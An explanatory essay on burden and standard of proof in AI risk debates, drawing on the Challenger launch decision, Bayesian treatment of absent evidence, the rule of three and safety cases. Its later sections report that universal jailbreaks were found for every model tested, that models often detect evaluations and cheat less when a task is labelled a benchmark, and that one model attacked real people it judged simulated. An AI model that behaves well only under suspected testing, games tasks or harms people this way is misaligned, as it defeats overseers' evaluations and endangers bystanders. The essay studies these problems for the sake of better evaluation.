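# "Not Shown to Be Safe" and "Shown to Be Dangerous" in AI Risk Debates

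## Shown dangerous, shown safe, and neither

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often confuse the claim that a system is dangerous with the claim that nobody has shown it to be safe. The second claim is about the evidence rather than the system, and it can be true of a harmless system as well as a dangerous one. Likewise, a system that nobody has shown to be dangerous may still be unsafe.

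An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules that programmers wrote by hand. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable models. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its code, so much of what developers know about its safety comes from evaluations, which cover only the situations their designers thought to include.

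The confusion is older than AI, and a decision from 1986 shows it unusually well.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers and Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets in Utah, discussed by telephone whether cold weather should delay the next morning's launch of Challenger. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised Thiokol's work. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the call from testimony.

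Thiokol built each booster in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The forecast put the overnight low at 18°F (-8°C) and the rings at about 29°F by launch time. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, inspected the boosters from that flight and found that gas had blown past the first ring, leaving arcs of jet-black grease. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalled that his memory of this inspection drove the effort to stop the launch. Rubber is stiff when cold, and he compared sealing a joint with it to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

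Marshall's managers objected that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. They asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then left the line for half an hour. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives made the decision without polling the engineers. When the company came back, it called the data inconclusive and recommended launch. The next morning a joint in the right booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

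### Who had to prove what

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The executives looked for that proof and didn't find it. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who felt that the engineers had to show "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, which was the reverse of a normal review.

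Lund's and Boisjoly's complaint involves the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the default. The burden of proof falls on the side that must produce the evidence and loses if it does not. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence has to be, and the default is what happens if nobody meets the burden. Under NASA's written procedure, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready, so the burden lay on those who wanted to fly, and the shuttle stayed on the ground without a certificate. On Lund's and Boisjoly's account, the call moved the burden to the people who wanted to wait, raised the standard to near certainty and made launching the default.

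Others on the call denied this. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol executive who signed the final recommendation, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had only asked Thiokol to look at the data again. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of the Marshall center history *Power to Explore*, booster manager Lawrence Mulloy believed Marshall had kept to the usual roles and had never asked for proof that a ring would fail. But Marshall's own resident manager at the launch site told a Thiokol colleague that the roles had reversed, and his remark is hard to explain as Thiokol defending itself.

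Both accounts may be partly right. Thiokol had certified the boosters on 9 January, and Mulloy pointed out that no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. He thought Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch. To someone who believes a certificate has settled the matter, it seems natural to ask anyone who challenges it late for evidence. But the certificate had weak support at low temperatures. Lund conceded that Thiokol had not fired its full-scale motors below 40°F. Mulloy could cite two tests at 30°F in which a ring sealed, but engineers had run those in a test device, not an actual joint. The original burden of proof was therefore still unmet for a launch at 29°F.

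The standard of proof mattered as much as the burden. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, told The Public's Radio for *40 years after Challenger* (2026) that "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe", because one would have to show that the rings were going to fail. That is true only if "unsafe" means "certain to fail". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, made this point to Boisjoly at the hearing. Five of the six seals held on the day, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers believed that the cold had raised the probability of failure to an intolerable level, and Boisjoly agreed when Feynman said so. Evidence can support that kind of claim even if nobody is certain how a particular launch will go.

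### Hazard, risk and assurance

A hazard is something about a system that could cause harm, whether or not it has. The booster joint was a hazard from the day Thiokol designed it. It became a demonstrated hazard, meaning one supported by positive evidence, when engineers found gas escaping past the rings. Six months before the launch, Boisjoly warned in a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, that the company stood "in jeopardy of losing a flight".

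Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Everyone on the call knew how bad a burned-through joint would be, but they disagreed about how likely it was. People throughout the shuttle programme had similar disagreements about likelihood. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

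Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because tests and flights in mild weather might give some assurance about another mild day but very little about a freezing one. Absent assurance is the lack of such confidence, which does not by itself show whether the system is dangerous.

### Three states of evidence

Suppose people agree on a use and on the largest risk they will accept. The system's risk is then either above that limit or not. The evidence, however, can be in any of three states:

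- **Shown dangerous:** the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the risk is above the limit.
- **Shown safe enough:** the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the risk is within the limit.
- **Neither:** the evidence is too weak, or too mixed, for either conclusion.

The gap between "shown dangerous" and "shown safe" can be wide. Let *q* be the confidence, given the available evidence, that the risk is above the limit, and let *c* be the standard of proof, which is above one half. The system is shown dangerous if *q* is at least *c*, and shown safe enough if *q* is at most 1 − *c*. With a standard of 95%, any *q* between 5% and 95% counts as neither. So someone can truthfully say that nobody has shown a system to be dangerous while thinking it 90% likely that it is. Real disputes seldom have such numbers, and people often demand more proof from one side than the other, but a stricter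 standard always leaves more cases in the middle.

A system can have a demonstrated hazard without being "shown dangerous". Petrol is a demonstrated hazard in every car that burns it, yet most people accept the risk of driving.

The charts that people discussed on the call on the evening of 27 January did not show the Challenger launch to be either dangerous or safe. Some warm motors had leaked gas, some cold ones had not, and Lund testified that this kept him from concluding that temperature was the cause. Better evidence was available, but *The Challenger Accident* points out that nobody had plotted ring damage against temperature for all 24 earlier flights. The rings in these joints were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights below 63°F. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is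 about 1 in 300.

That figure does not give the probability of disaster at 29°F, which was far colder than any of those flights. It does make the link with cold, which Marshall disputed, hard to dismiss. "Neither" therefore describes what a particular group has worked out from the evidence by a particular time, and the group can sometimes change that by graphing data it already has.

### From evidence to conclusions

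"It is dangerous" and "it is safe" are factual conclusions. "Stop" and "go ahead" are practical ones. A factual question can stay open for years, but a launch decision cannot, because waiting for more evidence is itself a decision to stop for now. When the evidence shows neither danger nor safety, people tend to make one of four moves:

- not shown safe, so dangerous
- not shown dangerous, so safe
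- not shown safe, so stop
- not shown dangerous, so go ahead

In a dispute about ice before the Challenger launch, "not shown safe" turned into "dangerous". On the morning of the launch, ice covered parts of the launch tower, and Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle's orbiter, could not predict where it would go when the engines lit. One Rockwell vice president told NASA that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Another, John Peller, thought serious damage was "probably an unlikely event" but could not prove that it wouldn't happen. Both were saying that safety had not been shown. Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's shuttle division, feared for the orbiter's heat-shielding tiles but said the main concern was the unknown, since nobody had launched in such conditions. Petrone nevertheless told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was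 "not safe to launch", and later agreed before the commission investigating the accident that the recommendation had been "unsafe to fly".

Petrone may have meant "do not launch", since engineers do use "not safe" in that way. The loose wording still led to misunderstanding. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not hear a "no-go" in what Rockwell said, and the manager who ran the meeting remembered a small additional risk that nobody could quantify. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and determined that the ice was not a cause of the accident.

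Managers had been making the opposite mistake for years, treating "not shown dangerous" as "safe". Shuttles kept returning with eroded rings but no disaster, and managers came to accept the fault as what the Rogers Commission called "an acceptable flight risk". On the January 1985 flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the design has failed, and the bridge has no safety factor even though it is still standing. He also compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving one round is little reassurance about the next.

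Calling a system dangerous because it hasn't been shown to be safe, or safe because it hasn't been shown to be dangerous, treats a lack of evidence as if it were evidence about the system. A lack of evidence can carry some weight, but how much depends on how likely people were to have found a real danger by then.

Inconclusive evidence can justify a decision only when combined with a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Thiokol first recommended against launching because the flight had not been shown to be safe. Lund said that the company was worried about the unknown, and did not claim that the rings would fail. Robert Rummel, a member of the commission, stated the rule behind this recommendation at the hearing when he said that if there is real doubt about flight safety, "you simply don't fly". Thiokol's final recommendation followed the opposite rule, that inconclusive data were grounds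 to launch. Both recommendations follow logically once their respective rules are accepted.

Under that rule, someone can consistently say "stop" while thinking that a system is probably safe. Peller thought the ice was unlikely to cause serious damage, but a rule requiring Rockwell to prove safety would still have kept the shuttle on the ground. The commission called the launch questionable because of the ice, even though it knew by then that the ice had not caused the accident. It objected that NASA seemed to require proof of danger when it should have required proof of safety. Similarly, a frontier developer can delay a model because its evaluations were too short to be conclusive, without claiming that the model is dangerous.

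The rule is hard to choose because stopping by default has drawbacks too. People usually cite Mulloy's best-known remark from that night, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?", as evidence of pressure on the engineers. Mulloy told the commission that a firm 53°F limit might have kept the shuttle on the ground until spring, and that people should think carefully before adopting one. His argument about a standing rule for every winter launch deserved an answer, but Thiokol's engineers were asking NASA only to wait for a warmer day.

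## What missing evidence can and cannot prove

A failure to find danger means more if the search was likely to succeed, and probability theory can say how much more.

### The argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that something is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. The philosopher John Locke described it in the seventeenth century, and logic textbooks have since listed it as a fallacy, an argument that seems correct but isn't. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives a typical example: "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't".

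The textbooks' objection is that a claim can be false even though nobody has disproved it. The objection applies to both "not shown safe, so dangerous" and "not shown dangerous, so safe". The second argument is also common outside AI. *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, an article on chemicals that harm children's development, criticises people who assume a substance is harmless because nobody has proved it harmful.

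Scientists routinely rely on arguments from missing evidence. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" is a good argument after several large trials, even though it has much the same form as "Ghosts exist, because no one has shown that they don't." The form alone therefore can't be what makes the ghost argument bad. *Public health reasoning* defends arguing from ignorance as a practical way to think about health problems when knowledge has gaps.

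Oaksford and Hahn (2004) proposed another explanation in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, arguing that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. On their Bayesian view, an argument's strength depends on how plausible the conclusion was beforehand and how much more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. The ghost argument is weak on both counts, because ghosts were implausible to begin with and, since nobody has a test that could detect one, the lack of a disproof is very little evidence that they exist.

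Failing to find evidence of something can be evidence that it isn't there. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that this holds under modest conditions, contrary to the popular motto "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the motto in 2002 about the failure to find banned weapons in Iraq. Suppose that someone has looked for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, and that tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has. A lack of tracks is then more likely if no bear has visited, so finding none lowers the chance that one did. The change may be small, and other evidence may point the other way.

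Stephens adds that the motto is right when nobody has looked. A person who never goes outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came by. The phrase "no evidence" often hides whether anyone has looked. In April 2020 the World Health Organization said there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from a second infection. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that this could mean that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they had not looked yet. Only the first reading implies that immunity was unlikely.

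### How much a clean test proves

Two numbers describe how well a test separates hazardous systems from harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the chance that it raises an alarm when the hazard is present, and its false alarm rate is the chance that it raises one when the hazard is absent. A result is clean if the test raises no alarm.

Let *p* be the chance of a hazard before the test, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the hazard is there despite a clean result:

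P(hazard | clean) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the chance that the system has the hazard and the test misses it, and the denominator is the chance of a clean result whether or not the system has the hazard.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some hazard, such as a tendency to delete files users want to keep, and their test has a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have the hazard and 800 would not. If the test's sensitivity is 90%, it misses 20 of the 200 and correctly passes 760 of the 800. So 780 models get a clean result, and 20 of them, or about 2.6%, have the hazard. If the sensitivity is only 30%, the test misses 140 of the 200. Then 900 models get a clean result, and 140 of them, or about 15.6%, have the hazard.

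The evaluators could truthfully report in both cases that they tested the model and found nothing, even though the chance of a hazard fell to about an eighth of its earlier value in one case and barely changed in the other. A clean test result therefore means little without an estimate of the test's sensitivity.

An alarm from the weak test is much stronger evidence than a clean result. Among the 1,000 models, the test would give 60 true alarms and 40 false ones, so an alarm raises the chance of a hazard from 20% to 60%. This is why finding a danger is usually more conclusive than not finding one. Hahn and colleagues show that if a hazard is 50% likely before testing, an alarm supports "hazardous" more strongly than a clean result supports "harmless" whenever the test avoids false alarms better than it detects hazards and does better than guessing overall. Many medical and psychological tests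 meet these conditions. But a very sensitive test that often gives false alarms is more convincing when it comes back clean.

Repeating a weak test can help. If each run has an independent 30% chance of catching the hazard, eight clean runs reduce the chance that the hazard is present to about 2.1%, slightly lower than after one clean run of a test with a 90% chance of catching it. But independence is a strong assumption. If the test never puts the model in the situation that triggers the hazard, every run will miss it for the same reason, and the last seven runs add no evidence.

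Evaluators rarely know the sensitivity of their tests. They can estimate it by training a hazard into a model and counting how often the test detects it, much as airport security managers send fake weapons through the scanners. The estimate will be too high if planted hazards are easier to find than accidental ones.

### When failing to show safety is a warning

The same arithmetic works in the other direction, when a developer tries to show that a system is safe and fails. What matters then is how often a safe system would fail too. Call that share *u*, and take "safe" to mean free of the hazard in question. If every hazardous system would fail, the theorem becomes:

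P(hazard | safety not shown) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*]

Failing to show safety is strong evidence of a hazard only when a safe system could normally have shown it. In another example with 1,000 systems, 200 are hazardous, and all 200 fail to show that they are safe. If 95% of the 800 safe systems also fail, that adds 760 failures, and a system that fails has about a 21% chance of being hazardous, compared with 20% for all systems. If only 10% of the safe systems fail, that adds 80 failures, and the chance rises to about 71%.

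For an AI model, *u* depends on what the developer is trying to show. Any harmless model should be able to refuse a fixed list of dangerous requests, so failing that test is a real reason to worry. But nobody has an accepted way to show that a highly capable model will never act against its users' wishes. Developers would fail to show this even for a harmless model, so their failure is little evidence that a model is harmful.

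The Challenger launch was a case of high *u*. Thiokol had not tested full-scale motors in such cold, so it could not have shown that the joint was safe even if it had been. The evidence of danger came from damaged O-rings on earlier flights.

Some logicians think the real fault in an argument from ignorance is that it shifts the burden of proof, by asking doubters to disprove a claim that its supporters should defend. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the argument as bad without explaining why. A lack of counter-evidence is sometimes a good reason to believe a claim, and then the person who offers it has met the burden instead of shifting it. Whether it is a good reason in a particular case depends on the probabilities.

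A rule about the burden of proof does not change those probabilities. If a regulator refuses to approve a system that has a 21% chance of being hazardous, the chance is still 21% afterwards, so the refusal is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

### How people weigh missing evidence

Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether ordinary judgements follow this pattern. In the first, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another about public transport, cloning, environmental law or how children learn language. The researchers varied whether the argument was positive (privatising transport is beneficial) or negative (it is not beneficial), how reliable its source was (for example, a research body or passers-by in a television street interview), and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. Participants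 rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be.

| What the researchers varied | Average rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reliable: 5.58 | Unreliable: 3.21 |
| Direction of the argument | Positive: 4.53 | Negative: 4.27 |
| Listener's earlier belief | Stronger: 4.47 | Weaker: 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and went the way the Bayesian account predicts. The source mattered about nine times as much as whether the argument was positive or negative. However, a research body that calls privatisation "not beneficial" is giving an opinion, not reporting that it looked for benefits and found none. So the small gap between positive and negative arguments may understate how differently people treat evidence that is truly missing.

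The second experiment dealt with that kind of evidence, using an idea from the philosopher Douglas Walton. He argued in 1992 that what someone can conclude from not finding a thing depends on how complete the search was. In his example, the timetable for the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle does not list Hatfield. A passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there, because a timetable is meant to list every stop. Philosophers call this completeness "epistemic closure".

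Evidence can be more or less complete. Hahn and colleagues imagine someone organising a staff picnic who remarks that a colleague, Smith, "hasn't said that he's not coming". The listener learns nothing about Smith from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but can conclude that he is coming if everybody has. In between, the more people have replied, the safer it is to expect him.

The picnic example matters because it has the same form as the argument for ghosts: nobody has denied it, so it is true. To find out whether people always reject that form, the researchers gave 72 Cardiff undergraduates arguments about a secret treaty, a library book, a train stop and a hospital procedure. The arguments about the treaty, for example, took four forms:

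- a newspaper article reports the treaty, so it exists
- no article denies the treaty, so it exists
- an article denies the treaty, so it does not exist
- no article reports the treaty, so it does not exist

Each student saw one form for each topic. On every topic, a direct report convinced students more than either kind of silence. The "not denied, therefore true" form averaged 3.36 out of 10, which was significantly above zero, but that is a low bar because zero meant "not convinced at all". The library book is better evidence that this form can convince people, because there it scored 6.16, against 4.0 for "not reported, therefore false". Students seem to have assumed that a catalogue reliably records when a book is missing. The order was reversed for the train and the hospital procedure, and there was no significant difference for the treaty.

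These experiments measured which arguments students find persuasive, not which are correct. They do show that people don't treat all arguments from ignorance alike, and that how much weight people give to a source's silence depends on the source.

In a follow-up study, *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested what people infer when a source could have given good news and didn't. They asked 95 undergraduates whether a fictional applicant, James, should be accepted to study mathematics. Ratings of James fell when his mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. The same sentence had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term, and it slightly raised his ratings when it followed strong praise for his mathematics from the teacher. The students evidently reasoned that a teacher who knew James to be good at mathematics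 would have mentioned it.

As in the 71% case, a weak reference counts against a mathematician because a good one would normally have got a better reference. The same inference applies to a developer that publishes its results on easy safety tests but leaves out a harder one that its competitors routinely report. A reader has grounds for suspicion if the developer could easily have run the test and would have wanted to publish a good result. The omission is much weaker evidence if the test is new or few developers can afford it.

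### The rule of three

Often people already know that a system can fail and want to know how often it will. The rule of three is a simple formula that shows what a run of successes proves about the failure rate.

Suppose that a system fails with probability *r* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

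(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 such trials, the limit is about 1%.

"95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. That chance also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand, as in the Bayesian examples. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

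The rule shows why the shuttle's record before Challenger proved so little. Twenty-four flights without a disaster put the chance of losing a shuttle below about 12% per flight, with 95% confidence. That was consistent with both the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Confirming the engineers' figure from flights alone would have taken about 300 launches without a loss, and confirming the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000.

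Scale causes a similar problem with AI models. If a developer runs 1,000 realistic trials and sees no harmful behaviour, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. That may be good enough for a tool that one office uses a few times a day, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could produce up to 300,000 harmful ones daily without contradicting the test.

### Driverless cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove they were as safe as human drivers. In the United States, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the exact form of the rule of three, Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and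 night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That was the easiest case, because it assumed that nobody would die. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the same hundred cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence.

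When "Driving to Safety" was published in 2016, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record only put an upper limit on the death rate of about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the rate for human drivers. It was almost no evidence that the cars were less deadly than human drivers, because even very dangerous cars would probably have gone that far without a fatal crash.

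Google's project later became Waymo, which now runs robotaxis in several American cities. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles with no human driver through March 2026. Its latest figure, through the end of June, is over 270 million, which Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives as 271 million. The fleet added about 50 million miles in those three months, which would have taken Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars more than two years.

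The new total is close to 275 million miles, but it does not meet their test because it counts all miles driven, while the test requires that many miles without a death. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, and numbers that small allow only a rough comparison.

The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck. The comparison depends on how Waymo estimated the crashes human drivers would have had in the same places, and Loupia advises some caution about the method. But an independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), also found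 fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles.

Kalra and Paddock were right about the arithmetic, and right that testing driverless cars before they went on sale or carried passengers could not prove them safe against fatal crashes. But they assumed a small test fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, one participant noted that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A fleet can be that large only if the public is already using it. In practice, the strongest evidence that driverless cars are safe came after regulators had allowed them on the roads, and early passengers and pedestrians bore the risk while that evidence was being collected.

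### One failure in a billion hours

For some systems, even a very large fleet is too small to demonstrate the required safety through testing. The usual target for an airliner's flight controls is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that, or about 340,000 years for one system. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years.

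The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found that none worked. One is to measure how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and project the trend forward, but they showed that this also takes an impossible amount of testing when the target failure rate is so low. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in a thousand hours, independently, all three would fail together only once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their versions do not fail independently. Showing that a particular set of versions did fail independently would take as many hours of testing as the method was meant to save.

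Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, found a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. Suppose someone with no earlier opinion about a program watches it run for *t* hours without failing. Under a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99% chance of getting through the next 10 hours but only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, so an even chance of getting through a billion hours would require a billion hours without failure first.

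Neither paper claims that highly reliable software is impossible. Airliners have flown with it for decades, and it may well have met the target from the start. But testing cannot show this in advance, so confidence has to come partly from other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A safety case is one way to combine such evidence. A large AI model is neither simple nor written to a precise specification, so its developers depend more on testing than the makers of flight controls do.

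### Where the arithmetic fails

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble future use. This assumption is reasonable for a coin or a light bulb but often false for AI systems. When it is false, the number the formula produces does not describe the risk.

A clean test record can stop being good evidence of safety when the system changes. Strictly, 300 clean trials are evidence only about the version tested. Developers retrain models, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools, and each change can introduce behaviour that the old trials could not have revealed. The old results may still be informative, but only if there is reason to think the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. A change of setting also weakens the evidence. Waymo's record in five cities is good evidence about its safety there, but much weaker evidence about its safety in a city with heavy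 snow.

The assumption also fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model ignore its safety rules. A test of 300 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users will rarely come across it. But an attacker searches for the prompt that works, and once he has found it he can use it every time, so the failure rate for him is close to 100%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had its staff look for such weaknesses by attacking the models' safeguards. The government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model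 generations. Hours of expert effort are a more useful measure here than a failure rate because they give some idea of who could break in. They are little evidence of what an attacker with more time or a better idea could do.

The assumption can fail in a third way, which has no counterpart in cars or rocket seals, because the model may notice that it is being tested. In Stephens's bear-track example, suppose that a friend staying at the cabin covers up any tracks he sees. The snow then looks the same whether or not a bear has visited, so finding no tracks proves nothing. A hazardous model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test similarly hides the evidence of its own danger.

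Models now routinely suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings.

In the worst case, a hazardous model would behave well in all of the 96% of runs in which it suspected a test. A test with 90% sensitivity would then work only in the remaining 4%, so its real sensitivity on a single run would be 3.6%. That is below the 5% false alarm rate in the earlier example, and a clean result would leave the chance of a hazard unchanged at about 20%. The 96% figure is not evidence that this is happening, because a model can suspect a test and still act exactly as it otherwise would. Evaluators need to know how much the suspicion changes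 the model's behaviour.

There is little published evidence on how awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal activity had linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had acknowledged part of the problem in August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe".

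One way to measure the effect is to run the same test with and without an obvious clue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, reports the comparison for a single task and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, an evaluator whose tests were as recognisable as that line would see about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 does without such a clue. The evaluator also could not have relied on a check of Fable 5.1 to predict how strongly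 the clue would affect Fable 5.2.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a stronger reason to doubt its good behaviour than to excuse its bad behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model that believes nothing is real could in principle cause false alarms by doing things in a test that it would never do outside one. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears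 to think it is in a simulation, because a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake can do real damage.

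## Who has to persuade whom in a safety case

When testing alone cannot show that a system is safe, engineers combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Whoever wants to run the system has to write the case and persuade someone else, often a regulator, to accept it. The burden of proof is therefore on the operator, and where the law requires an accepted case, the system stays off unless the case is accepted.

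*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Oil companies, carmakers and air forces later adopted the method, and AI developers have begun to use it.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose an oil company has to show that the people on one of its platforms would survive a major fire. In its safety case, the company turns this objective into a top claim that, if a fire breaks out, everyone on board can shelter until rescuers take them off. It also sets the scope, such as the number of people, the weather and the size of the fire, because a claim that is true for 100 people on a calm day may be false for 200 people in a storm.

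They then divide the top claim into smaller claims that someone can check:

- everyone can reach the shelter from wherever they are working
- its walls will withstand the fire for two hours
- smoke will not get in during that time
- rescuers can take everyone off within two hours

Each of these needs evidence, such as the times from evacuation drills or the results of a furnace test on a wall panel. It also needs an argument, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a bridge between the evidence and the claim. The furnace test supports the claim about the walls only if the furnace was as hot as burning gas and the builders made the real wall the same way as the panel. People writing a safety case can easily leave the argument out, because a test report filed under a claim looks like proof of it.

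The smaller claims must also be enough together to establish the top claim. The four above are not, because an explosion could wreck the shelter before anyone got there. Small doubts also add up, so a reviewer who is 95% confident in each of four claims may be only 80% confident that all four are true.

The reviewer looks for gaps in the safety case and can accept the case, reject it or ask for more. A system whose case is rejected may still be safe. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, notes that some systems prove acceptably safe in operation even though the argument for them was "full of holes".

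### Piper Alpha

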